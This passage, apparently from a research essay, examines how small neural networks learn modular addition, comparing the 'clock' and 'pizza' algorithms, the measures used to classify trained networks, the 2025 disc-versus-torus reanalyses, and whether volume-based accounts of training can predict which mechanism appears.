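But that can't be the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues also gave the one-hidden-layer adding network separate embeddings for its two inputs, and it behaved much like the original adding network even though it can compute everything the concatenating network can. The embeddings of 59 numbers span at most 59 dimensions, so two sets of them can fit into a 256-entry vector without overlapping. The sum then keeps a and b apart just as concatenation does, and the next layer can apply separate weights to each. Training could have produced the concatenating network's solution but usually produced something closer to the ordinary adding network's. Limits on what an architecture can compute don't explain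 this result, so a theory of which solutions training tends to produce would have to explain it.

### Networks missing from the map

The main plots leave out most of the networks because they include only circular ones, those whose embeddings form circles. Only 34.31% of the one-layer runs were circular, and the share was between 6% and 12% in networks with two to four layers. A theory could correctly predict the algorithm in every circular one-layer network and still make no prediction for about two-thirds of the one-layer runs.

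To decide which networks were circular, Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of the embeddings, the four directions along which they vary most. For each component, they calculated the share of its variation across the 59 numbers that a wave of a single frequency could account for. The average of the four shares is the network's circularity, which had to be at least 99.5% for the network to count as circular. Their two example networks scored around 99.8%.

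This cut-off is strict. Even if three of the components are perfect waves, the network fails the test if more than 2% of the variation in the fourth lies outside its main frequency. The measure can also miss two perfect circles of about the same size, because the principal components can mix their frequencies, which makes each component look like a poor wave. Some networks classed as non-circular may therefore have circles.

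Other networks are clearly non-circular. In one, the embeddings varied mainly along a line, with the numbers spaced along it in a rearranged order. In another, they traced a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how such networks add. They reported that non-circular networks appeared at low attention rates and became more common with depth, and that including them made the plots noisier. They also list symmetric gradients as a feature of these networks, so classifying by gradient symmetricity alone could mislabel some of them as pizzas.

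The map does not depend entirely on the circularity filter. Circularity was not well defined for networks with separate embeddings or an equals sign, so Zhong and colleagues plotted those networks without the filter and still saw the transition. Only a small share of the deeper networks' runs were circular, however, so for those networks the map is a poor guide to what a typical run learns.

They also removed every run that did not reach 100% accuracy on the validation pairs. Most runs passed, and leaving out failures makes sense when comparing two ways of getting the right answer. But failures may be more common at some attention rates or widths than at others. Anyone forecasting a new run would have to count both failed and non-circular networks as "neither".

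### What the ends of the dial can test

At α = 0, attention cannot multiply, so that end of the map tests what the network can express, not what training prefers.

Constant attention does not strictly rule out the clock's pattern of scores. The input to the hidden layer is x₂ + A(x₁ + x₂), so b enters both directly and through the matrix A, while a enters only through A. With a suitable A, a hidden unit could respond to the two inputs with different phases, as in the concatenating network. The equals sign removes b's direct contribution if the network gives its answer at the last position, because the vector added directly then comes from the equals sign. The results were very similar with and without the equals sign, so this direct contribution probably makes little difference.

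The results at α = 1, where attention is fully trainable, are more informative about training. A network there can reproduce constant attention by giving both inputs the same score, which makes s zero and leaves only the average of the two value vectors. Weight decay even pushes toward this, because the scores become equal when the weights that produce them shrink to zero. The pizza is therefore available at α = 1, so the clocks that appear there reflect what training finds when both algorithms are possible.

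Between the ends, both algorithms are available, but their costs change. Suppose that two heads have opposite value vectors and opposite scores. Their additive terms cancel and their multiplicative terms reinforce each other, which gives

α·tanh(s/2)·(v₁ − v₂)

This term is a pure product for any α above zero, but at α = 0.1 it is only a tenth as strong as at α = 1. To compensate, the matrices that produce and pass on the value vectors need ten times the combined strength, which weight decay penalizes. The pizza's additive term grows as α falls, but it only doubles over the whole range. Low attention rates therefore put the clock at a disadvantage without ruling it out, so the middle of the map is the most useful part for testing theories of which algorithm training tends to produce.

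### One set of training conditions

Zhong and colleagues used the same p, fraction of pairs used for training, learning rate and weight decay for the whole map. The boundary might lie elsewhere, or be less sharp, under other settings.

Work on grokking gives some reason for caution about attributing differences between networks to their architecture. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compared transformers with simpler networks that add their embeddings, and measured the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In an earlier comparison, which used a poor choice of weight decay and learning rate for the transformer, the transformer's delay was 2.18 times as long as the simpler network's. With better settings for each type, the ratio fell to 1.11, so most of the apparent effect of architecture came from the training settings.

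The same study found that the effect of the activation function can reverse. Networks with four hidden layers and GeLU generalised in none of the five runs under one set of conditions, but in all five under another, about four times faster than with ReLU. These results concern when a network generalises, not which algorithm it learns, but they make it risky to assume that the 2023 map, or its GeLU version, would look the same with different settings.

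Later papers have not retraced the boundary at intermediate values of α, so the evidence for it still comes from the 2023 experiments. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers under many combinations of settings, but only at α = 0 and α = 1. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, whose reanalysis found a large overlap between the two attention types, used the same two values. They also trained differently, with batches of 59 pairs, 90% of the table for training and a weight decay penalty of at most 0.000025 for the transformers.

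Those experiments also can't show how often each algorithm appears under fixed conditions, because practically no two networks had the same settings. Each run had its own random attention rate, and in the second set its own random width too. Near the boundary, two neighboring networks might learn different algorithms because of their random starts or because of a small difference in attention rate. Separating these causes would take many runs with the same settings.

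## Classifying a trained network

To count how often training produces each algorithm, researchers need a way to label every trained network. Zhong and colleagues examined their two example networks closely, one circle at a time, and turned their findings into measures that a program could apply to every run. The clock and pizza formulas also give the scores that a perfect clock or pizza would get, which makes the published values easier to interpret.

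### Checking for circles

Both formulas assume that the embeddings form circles, so the first check is circularity, which measures how closely the first four principal components follow single waves and has to reach 99.5%. Each component assigns a value to every number, v₀ to v₅₈, and the share of its variation that follows a wave of frequency k is

2·|Σ vⱼ·e^(2πi·jk/p)|² / (p·Σ vⱼ²)

where both sums run over all 59 numbers. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so the wave can start anywhere in its cycle.

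The formula treats each component separately and doesn't check whether two components have the same frequency. Plotting two components against each other can give a circle if their frequencies match, but gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two vibrations at different rates, if they differ. McCracken and colleagues found both shapes in a network that adds modulo 91. Its first two components had frequency 35 and the next two had frequency 8, so the first and second formed a circle while the first and third formed a looping curve. They concluded that mismatched pairs explain all the non-circular embeddings reported in 2023. Mismatched pairs may well explain the looping plots, but they can't be the whole reason those networks failed the filter, because four pure waves score 100% whatever their frequencies.

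A likelier reason is that single components blended the waves of circles of similar size. This happened in a network from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs. The network, a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113 with perfect accuracy, had four frequencies, each accounting for 17% to 27% of the variation in its embeddings. The first two principal components held only 30% of the variation, and plotting the embeddings on them showed a shapeless cloud. When 575-lab projected the embeddings onto a separate plane for each frequency, all four circles appeared, and between 97.6% and 99.6% of the signal in each plane followed the expected wave. Components as blended as these would fail the 99.5% test. Searching for circles by frequency could therefore recover some of the networks that the 2023 map left out.

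Four components also cover at most two circles, and these networks usually have more. The settings don't fix the number. An earlier 575-lab run with the same configuration, random seed and data ended with five frequencies instead of four because of tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor.

### Isolating one circle

The next step is to plot the correct logit on a grid with a row for each value of a − b and a column for each value of a + b. Because 59 is odd, each cell corresponds to exactly one input pair. Only the pizza's correct logit depends on a − b, so a perfect pizza would produce horizontal stripes and a perfect clock would produce a uniform grid. Zhong and colleagues saw stripes in the constant-attention network and none in the trainable-attention network.

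When a network has several circles, their stripes overlap and the pattern is harder to read. Circle isolation separates the circles' patterns by keeping only the part of the embeddings that lies along two chosen principal components, leaving all other weights unchanged, and running every input pair through the network again. This works only if the two components belong to the same circle, which is one reason the circularity check comes first.

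Isolating a single circle would also remove the doubled frequencies that made the pizza network examined by Yip and colleagues look like a clock. With constant attention, a wave can reach the hidden units only if it is in the embeddings.

In the trainable-attention network, the correct logits from isolated circles did not depend on a − b, as expected for a clock, but they did vary with a + b, whereas under the clock formula they would be constant. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network still adds the angles almost perfectly, but that its final scoring step becomes unreliable with only one circle. If so, isolating a circle can introduce patterns that the intact network doesn't have.

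To compare the isolated logits with each formula, Zhong and colleagues rescaled both to the same mean and variance, then calculated how much of the variance the formula explained across all 205,379 logits. For the three main circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% and the clock formula about 75.5%. For the three companion circles, their own formula explained 97.2% to 97.7%.

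The clock formula's measured score of 75% is no evidence that the network is a clock, because a perfect pizza would score slightly higher. The two formulas share the factor cos w(a+b−c), and their correlation over all inputs and answers is 2√2/π, or about 0.90. The square of this is 0.81, so each formula would explain about 80% of the variance in a perfect version of the other algorithm.

### Gradient symmetricity

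Inspecting circles one by one is slow, so Zhong and colleagues used two summary measures for the map. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the gradient of the logit for c with respect to E(a) gives the logit's rate of change with each entry of E(a), and the gradient with respect to E(b) does the same for E(b). The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this cosine over a set of triples (a, b, c).

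This is different from asking whether the network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. Both algorithms do, and their gradients still differ. A perfect pizza depends only on E(a) + E(b), so changing either embedding has the same effect and the score is 1. For a perfect clock with one circle, differentiating the logit gives

gradient for E(a) = (cos w(c−b), sin w(c−b))

gradient for E(b) = (cos w(c−a), sin w(c−a))

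The angle between these vectors is w(a−b), so their similarity is cos w(a−b). It is 1 when a = b and close to −1 when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. The cosines sum to 0 over all 59 differences, so a perfect clock scores 0. With several circles of equal weight, the similarity is the average of one cosine per circle, and the score is still 0.

Zhong and colleagues measured 99.37% for the constant-attention network. The small shortfall from 100% probably comes from the connection that carries b, but not a, around the attention step. The trainable-attention network scored 33.36%, about a third of the way from a perfect clock's score to a perfect pizza's.

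Sampling error doesn't explain that gap. Each published score is an average over only 100 randomly chosen triples, but the standard error for a perfect clock would be about 0.07 with one circle and about 0.04 with three equal circles. A score of 0.33 is more than four standard errors above zero in either case, so the network used as the standard example of a clock is not an ideal clock.

A network can get an intermediate score in at least two ways. Some circles might use the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm, a hybrid that Zhong and colleagues considered possible. Or each circle might combine both, since trainable attention always passes on a plain sum along with any product. The average doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In this network, the isolated circles did not vary with a − b, which counts against the first.

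High symmetricity is also weak evidence for a pizza. A network that starts by adding the embeddings scores 1 even when untrained, because the rest of the network never receives a and b separately. Constant attention comes close to this by design. Zhong and colleagues therefore used high symmetricity to rule out the clock and their other measure to identify the pizza.

The gradients also describe changes that no real input makes. At the right answer, the clock's gradient for a points straight out from the centre of the circle, so it measures what would happen if the circle were larger, even though no number lies outside the circle. Two networks could therefore produce identical logits for all 3,481 pairs and still have different symmetricity.

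### Distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance uses only the correct logits of real inputs. It groups the pairs by a − b, calculates the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group, and averages the 59 results. It then divides that average by the standard deviation over all pairs:

q = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

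q is 0 if a − b completely determines the correct logit and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. Differences in a − b can account for at most 1 − q² of the logit's total variance. Zhong and colleagues reported a q of 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the trainable-attention network, so a − b accounts for at most 97% of the variance in the first and at most 28% in the second.

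Distance irrelevance, q, is 0 for a perfect pizza, because all pairs with the same a − b have the same correct logit. It is undefined for a perfect clock, because the correct logit is the same for all pairs and both standard deviations in the ratio are zero. Any value measured in a real clock therefore comes from its imperfections, and depends on their pattern but not their size. If they are random and unrelated to a − b, q is about 0.99. If the only imperfection is a minute dependence on a − b, q is 0, the same as for a perfect pizza.

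Companion circles show why this could matter in practice. At the right answer, a main circle and a companion of strength g together contribute

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − g·cos w(a−b)

With g at about 0.42, the second term cancels 95% of the variance in the first. Suppose the correct logit also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.065, on a scale where the pizza factor runs from 0 to 1. The score would then be about 0.2 without the companion and 0.7 with it. The hidden layer doubles the angle in the same way in both cases, but the score would change from one typical of a pizza network to one typical of a clock network.

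Reporting the size of the variation would also help, for instance as the standard deviation of the correct logit divided by its mean, after subtracting each pair's average logit. This ratio would be 0% for a perfect clock, 48% for a perfect pizza with one circle and about 28% for one with three equal circles. For a pizza with the companion just described, it would be about 11%, still clearly different from a perfect clock.

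### Combining the two measures

When the measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza, because the pizza's logits, unlike the clock's, depend on a − b. In their experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a symmetricity close to 1. Low symmetricity with high distance irrelevance suggests a clock, while high values of both fit neither algorithm.

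| Measure | Perfect pizza | Constant-attention example | Perfect clock | Trainable-attention example | Cut-off on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.9937 | 0 | 0.3336 | 0.98 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 | 0.6 |

The cut-offs are open to some dispute. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range of distance irrelevance for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks, but they drew the boundary on the map at 0.6, so a network at 0.5 is in the clock range but on the pizza side of the boundary. The symmetricity cut-off of 0.98 is much closer to the value for a perfect pizza than to the value for a perfect clock. A network at 0.9 would fall on the clock side even though its gradients for the two inputs are nearly identical.

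Some networks are easy to classify. Zhong and colleagues found a pizza network at width 1,024 with fully trainable attention. It had a symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which made it slightly more pizza-like on both measures than their constant-attention example.

Single hidden units are less useful for telling the clock and pizza algorithms apart. McCracken and colleagues took one unit from each of the two published example networks and renumbered the inputs so that each unit's main frequency became 1. The resulting curves looked alike. But when they grouped the constant-attention network's units by frequency, they recovered one of the circles reported in 2023. Their group at frequency 15 matches the circle at frequency 44, because the two frequencies add up to the modulus, 59, and so their circles differ only in direction.

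### The 2025 recomputation

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measures in 2025 on new networks, 703 of each type. They computed symmetricity over all 59³ triples instead of a sample of 100, which removes the sampling error. The constant-attention and trainable-attention networks still overlapped substantially, though less on symmetricity than on distance irrelevance.

They think the measures detect whether hidden units have different phases for a and b. The gradients support this. If only one hidden unit is active, the cosine between the two gradients equals the cosine of the difference between its two phases. Equal phases give 1, a difference of 11° gives about 0.98, and a difference of 70° gives about 0.34. Distance irrelevance should respond to the same difference, because averaging over units with independent phases removes the pizza factor.

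On this reading, both measures track a continuous property of the hidden layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with trainable attention were spread widely between networks that add their embeddings and networks that concatenate them. They attribute each network's position to how far its units' phases have moved apart and how well its frequencies combine. Networks with constant attention were closer to the adding networks. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning different phases without trainable attention.

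They also measured how far apart the two distributions were, using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The discrepancy between constant and trainable attention was 0.775 for symmetricity and 0.208 for distance irrelevance, compared with 1.347 and 1.249 between the adding and concatenating networks.

The symmetricity result doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that the two attention types are very close on every measure. The distance between them is more than half the distance between the adding and concatenating networks, and is labelled a "very strong difference" in the paper's own table. The distance irrelevance result fits the conclusion much better. The case for a single algorithm is based mainly on the shapes of the hidden-layer representations (discs and tori), so the symmetricity result doesn't refute it, but it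 does show that the two types typically respond differently to changes in their two inputs.

The groups can be far apart on average and still overlap substantially, as men's and women's heights do. The overlap is the more serious problem for the clock–pizza test, because forecasting individual runs requires a label for each one.

Training settings may account for part of the overlap. The 2025 experiments used weaker weight decay, which may have left more of the companion circles in place. That would have raised the distance irrelevance of the constant-attention networks, bringing it closer to that of the clocks. Isolating the circles in both sets of networks before computing distance irrelevance would test this.

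## Whether the two are different algorithms

The overlap on both measures suggests that constant-attention and trainable-attention networks may be using the same algorithm. Two 2025 papers, written by largely the same researchers, argue that they are. According to McCracken and colleagues, both kinds of network follow one general procedure that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further, arguing that both kinds also represent their inputs in the same shapes, and that the clock described in 2023 doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, there may be no clock–pizza split for a theory to predict.

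### Simple neurons

Both papers model the hidden layer one unit at a time. A simple neuron is a hidden unit whose input, before the ReLU function, is

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b the unit responds to most strongly. According to McCracken and colleagues, a unit that responds most to a = 10 and b = 5, for example, has its largest output weight on the answer 15. The output phase is the sum φ_L + φ_R. When the two input phases are equal, this is the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses the same rule for units with independent phases, so one formula covers both cases.

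The formula contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b. This is unsurprising for constant attention, but trainable attention can multiply, so the formula could easily have failed there. McCracken and colleagues tested it by replacing hidden units in trained networks with fitted waves and checking whether the networks still gave the right answers. The networks had one to four layers and were trained over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, ten at each setting. Over most of the grid, accuracy stayed at 100% for both attention types when every first-layer unit was replaced by a simple neuron. In later layers, the transformers also needed waves in a + b.

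In an experiment with networks that add modulo 91, about a quarter of the runs had exceptions, in which some units combined several frequencies. Deleting those units made little difference to accuracy in the one such network that was examined closely.

### Approximate cosets

The proposed procedure relies on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be recovered from its remainders. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 can only be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

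In addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 completes exactly one turn every six numbers, so a unit with this frequency responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and the other multiples of 6, which form a coset. In addition modulo 67, six numbers cover only 66/67 of a turn, so the unit responds slightly less to 6 than to 0, and less again to 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset, meaning the numbers reached by taking equal steps from a central number, where each step changes the wave only slightly.

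The networks from 2023 can only use approximate cosets because 59 is prime. The pizza network has a group of units with frequency 15. At that frequency, adding 4 to a number moves it 60/59 of a turn, almost back to where it started, so a unit that responds strongly to 11 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 15. If 11 is the right answer, this group gives its highest score to 11, followed by 7 and 15. The other two frequencies also give 11 the highest score, but the runners-up are different (4 and 18 at frequency 17, 31 and 50 at frequency 3).

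This procedure is looser than the theorem's. Each wave is positive for 29 of the 59 answers, and the waves at all three frequencies are positive for nine answers, so the overlap alone doesn't identify 11. The network has to add up the scores, as it does in the last step of both the clock and the pizza.

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies such a sum needs. By their approximation, with slightly more than ln p randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least an even chance that the right answer will beat every other by about 16% of the maximum score. For p = 59, ln p is 4.1, and Yip and colleagues' main network used four frequencies. For p = 113, ln p is 4.7, and the network Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The estimate is roughly right, but it would fit clocks and pizzas equally well, because both add up cosines.

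The link to exact remainders is uncertain. Over 100,000 runs, networks without attention that added modulo 91 showed no preference for frequencies sharing a factor with 91, but all the architectures tested modulo 66 preferred exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues accept that networks could carry out the same procedure differently, using very different clock and pizza circuits to compute the waves. They compare the procedure to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Zhong and colleagues could accept the whole argument and still maintain that networks compute the waves in two different ways.

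### Discs and tori

The claim about shapes concerns those differences more directly. It starts by expanding the input of a simple neuron:

cos φ_L · cos wa − sin φ_L · sin wa + cos φ_R · cos wb − sin φ_R · sin wb

This is a weighted sum of four quantities, the two coordinates of a and the two coordinates of b. If both phases equal φ, the terms combine:

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

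Now only two quantities are left, and they are the coordinates of the pizza's vector sum.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues turn this into a theorem about all the simple neurons with one frequency. Imagine a table with a row for every input pair and a column for every unit. The table's rank is the smallest number of basic columns from which all the others can be built. If every unit has equal phases, the rank is 2, and the input pairs fill a disc:

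(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

If the phases are independent and there are enough units, the rank is 4, and the input pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b:

(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

The disc is a projection of the torus that sends each point (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) to (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two shapes belong to the same family. But the projection loses information, because opposite pairs with different sums all fall at the centre of the disc but stay separate on the torus. A network working from a torus can therefore avoid the pizza's weakness.

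There is a better argument for treating them as versions of one algorithm. The papers don't spell it out, but it follows from the formula for a simple neuron, which can also be written as

2 · cos((w(a−b) + Δ)/2) · cos((w(a+b) + φ_L + φ_R)/2)

where Δ is φ_L − φ_R. If Δ is zero, the first cosine is the familiar pizza factor. Any other value of Δ shifts the factor, so the unit is weakest at a different value of a − b. With many evenly spread units, the logit is proportional to

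(average of |cos((w(a−b) + Δ)/2)| over the units) · cos w(a+b−c)

If all values of Δ are equally common, the factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, and no longer depends on a − b. A torus network is in effect a mixture of pizzas whose outputs are weak at different values of a − b. If Δ is spread evenly between −90° and 90°, the factor still varies with a − b, but only from 0.90 down to 0.37 instead of from 1 down to 0. A network can therefore move gradually from the pizza's pattern of logits to the clock's, even if attention never multiplies anything.

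The theorem treats disc and torus as separate cases because even a tiny variation in Δ between units raises the rank above 2. A possible graded measure is the share of a unit's variation that lies in the plane of the disc, which is (1 + cos Δ)/2. This share is 1 when the phases are equal and averages ½ when they are independent.

### Tests on trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first looked at one frequency in each of four networks, including the pizza and clock examples that Zhong and colleagues had released. They applied principal component analysis to the inputs to the hidden units. In the network that concatenates its embeddings, four components each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, as expected for a torus. In the other three (the pizza, the clock and a network that adds its embeddings), two components accounted for more than 99%, and the input pairs formed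 a disc.

A perfect clock would also need only two components, but its points would lie on a circle. The disc is therefore good evidence that the hidden layer of the published clock network does not receive the sum of the angles, at least at frequency 21, the one plotted. Differences in training can't explain this result, because the network is the original one from 2023.

The next test covered 703 networks of each type. For every hidden unit, the researchers recorded the input pair that produced the strongest response and the centre of its activity. If a unit's phases are equal, both should lie on the line a = b. A perfect clock unit would respond equally strongly to all 59 pairs with the same sum, so its recorded peak could be anywhere along a line that crosses a = b. The recorded points were concentrated near a = b in networks with either type of attention but widely scattered in concatenating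 networks.

The researchers again used maximum mean discrepancy, where lower values mean more similar distributions. The values can be compared only within a column.

| Networks compared | Position of peak | Position of centre | Distance of centre from a = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.052 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.773 |
| Adding and trainable attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.752 |
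| Constant attention and concatenating | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.702 |
| Trainable attention and concatenating | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.639 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.915 |

The two attention types are by far the closest pair in every column. This is the paper's strongest statistical evidence, much clearer than the recomputed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

The table gives less clear evidence on whether the attention networks resemble networks that add their embeddings. In the last column, both attention types are slightly further from the adding networks than from the concatenating ones. The main text describes the first layer of the attention networks as mostly a vector-addition disc, while an appendix calls these networks "far from vector addition". The likely explanation is that the phases in adding networks are exactly equal, so even a small spread in the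 attention networks counts as a large difference. The attention networks probably have imperfect discs, but the two passages are hard to reconcile as written.

The last test counted holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used software to detect these features in clouds of points from networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 random starts for each model. In the first layer, both attention types and the adding networks mostly had discs, and the concatenating networks had tori. In later stages, the discs tended to become circles. The two attention types gave nearly identical results, except that trainable attention produced fewer discs in those later stages.

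But counting holes can't settle the dispute about clocks and pizzas. At a single frequency, the logits of a perfect clock form a circle, while those of a perfect pizza form a broad ring because the pizza factor shrinks some points towards the centre. Both shapes have one loop, however wide the ring is. For p = 59, the radius of the hole in a perfect pizza's ring is only about 3% of the ring's outer radius. The researchers note that their software often misses small holes, and every apparent disc they checked by hand in the logits was a ring whose hole the software had missed. The smaller number of discs with trainable attention could therefore reflect the difference described in 2023, although the paper doesn't test this.

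### Whether the clock has disappeared

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude from these results that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. In their view, the real contrast is between networks that concatenate their inputs and learn a torus, and the rest, which learn a disc.

The theorem alone doesn't support the claim about the clock, because it assumes simple neurons, which have no product terms, and so excludes the clock from the start. The evidence has to come from trained networks, and some of their units contain product terms. An appendix to the paper reports that a few first-layer units under trainable attention combine the simple-neuron formula with a wave in a + b at the same frequency. The paper describes attention as a weak nonlinear step that can't supply this wave to every unit. That fits the 2023 analysis by Nanda and colleagues, in which only two of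 the four heads multiplied waves of the same frequency.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a separate summary of the work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues in the same group, gives a more moderate account. It says that both architectures contain pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This seems to describe the evidence better than saying that the clock doesn't occur. The networks do multiply through attention, but they don't seem to rely on it alone.

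The definitions also differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look mainly at the input to the first hidden layer, but under the 2023 definition, a network with a disc there counts as a pizza only if its logits also follow the pizza pattern.

The published clock network appears to have a pizza-like hidden layer but clock-like logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues added up the activity of its hidden units at one frequency and found that the total peaked near a = b. They inferred that the logits must also depend on a − b. But the network never computes this total, and its high distance irrelevance, measured in 2023, had already shown that a − b explains little of the variation in its correct logits.

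Neither paper traces how one leads to the other. A varied Δ can't fully explain it, because a disc that holds 99% of the variation allows phase differences of only about 11° in a typical unit. Small product terms may contribute. If every unit had a suitably aligned product term with 1% of the variation, the terms would add about 0.17 to a pizza factor that runs from 0 to 1. Companion frequencies could flatten the logits further, as they did in the network Yip and colleagues studied. Part of the attention output also bypasses the hidden layer and goes straight to the final matrix.

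Gradient symmetricity may not simply measure whether phases are equal. In the same network, phase differences of 11° should give a score close to 1, but the published score is 0.33. This might be because other frequencies in the network have less equal phases, or because the gradients reflect changes to the embeddings that no real input makes.

The training settings complicate any comparison with the 2023 map. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used small batches and trained with the optimizer Adam instead of the related AdamW. Their weight decay penalties are much smaller than the 2023 factor of 2, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because AdamW shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion, while Adam adds the penalty to the gradient and then rescales it separately for each weight. The difference in weight decay could still affect whether small product terms remain after training.

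The two attention types also had different settings, with a learning rate three times as high and a penalty 25 times as large for trainable attention. The similarity between their phases is more impressive given these different settings, but the remaining differences can't be attributed to attention alone. McCracken and colleagues answer part of this concern, since their simple-neuron fits held over much of a wide grid of settings. However, their largest penalty was 0.001 and they too used Adam, so the grid didn't include the 2023 conditions.

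A direct test would be to train many networks with the 2023 recipe and measure, at each frequency, the phases, the product terms, and how the logits depend on a − b. One released network of each type is too small a sample to show what is typical.

Both papers have passed peer review, McCracken and colleagues' at NeurIPS 2025 and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' at ICLR 2026. Zhong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Other researchers still use the older terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the clock and the pizza as alternative algorithms. It also mentions the unification through approximate remainders, but credits it to a different group. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed as using the clock. Neither paper retests the distinction, so they show only that the 2025 view has not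 become standard.

### Three outcomes to predict

Someone who wants to predict "the algorithm" now has three possible outcomes to choose from.

| Outcome | What to measure | Constant attention | Trainable attention | Concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named algorithm | How the correct logit depends on a − b | Mostly pizza | Mostly clock at width 128 in 2023, with large overlap in 2025 | Clock-like, but not labelled clock |
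| Phase relation | How far φ_L and φ_R differ | Mostly disc | Mostly disc | Torus |
| Shared input–output map | Whether the logits are a sum of cosines in a + b − c | Yes, approximately | Yes, approximately | Yes, approximately |

The 2023 map records the named algorithm as its outcome. This outcome can differ between networks that answer every pair correctly, and possibly between runs with the same settings, as a test of volume or simplicity requires. But several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of logits, so a forecast of "clock" should mean only that the correct logit hardly depends on a − b, and whether attention multiplies should be forecast separately.

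The phase relation is closer to the mechanism and easier to define for each frequency. There is little to predict about it in the attention networks, because both types mostly learn discs. Concatenating networks are a more useful test because they can learn a disc by giving both inputs the same weights, yet training produces a torus. The adding network with separate embeddings for a and b can also represent either shape, and measuring its phases would show whether training favours a disc.

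The shared map is the most general outcome. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesise that all four architectures approximate one function, which takes a point on the torus to a point on the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

The output is the pair cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), so this is the angle-sum identity from the clock. In their account, the architectures differ only in the intermediate shapes through which they compute it. But almost any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly must approximate this function, so predicting it amounts to predicting that the network will generalise by using waves instead of memorising the table. A correct prediction wouldn't show that a volume or simplicity account can predict which of two generalising mechanisms the network will learn.

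## What a volume account predicts

To predict from volume whether a network will learn a clock or a pizza, we need to measure how much of the space of weight settings each algorithm occupies. The best-developed work on volume instead measures how much of that space produces each input–output function. Clocks and pizzas produce the same function, so this work can't distinguish them.

### One function, several mechanisms

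*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* introduced the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the network's outputs. Drawing the weights at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, gives each function f with probability P(f), which is the volume of the settings that produce f, weighted by the prior.

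These probabilities are very uneven. The paper's smallest network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew its weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. They extrapolated from these counts to estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training follows these probabilities in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For each function f, they compared the probability of getting f from randomly drawn weights, counting only networks that fit the training set perfectly, with the probability that ordinary training ends at f. They estimated the second probability by training between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment. The two probabilities agreed well across several architectures and datasets, which is good evidence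 that volume affects which function a network learns.

In those experiments, however, a function was just a list of labels for the test examples. If f* is the correct addition table, then

P(f*) = P(clock) + P(pizza) + P(any other correct mechanism)

and knowing the total wouldn't reveal how it splits. The stopping rule would also cause trouble, because Mingard and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. A network that groks is still memorising at that point.

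A finer definition of a function would include all 205,379 logits. Clocks and pizzas would then compute different functions, but so would almost any two trained networks, and each exact table of logits would have probability zero. It makes more sense to start from one trained network and measure the volume of similar parameter settings around it.

### Volume around a solution

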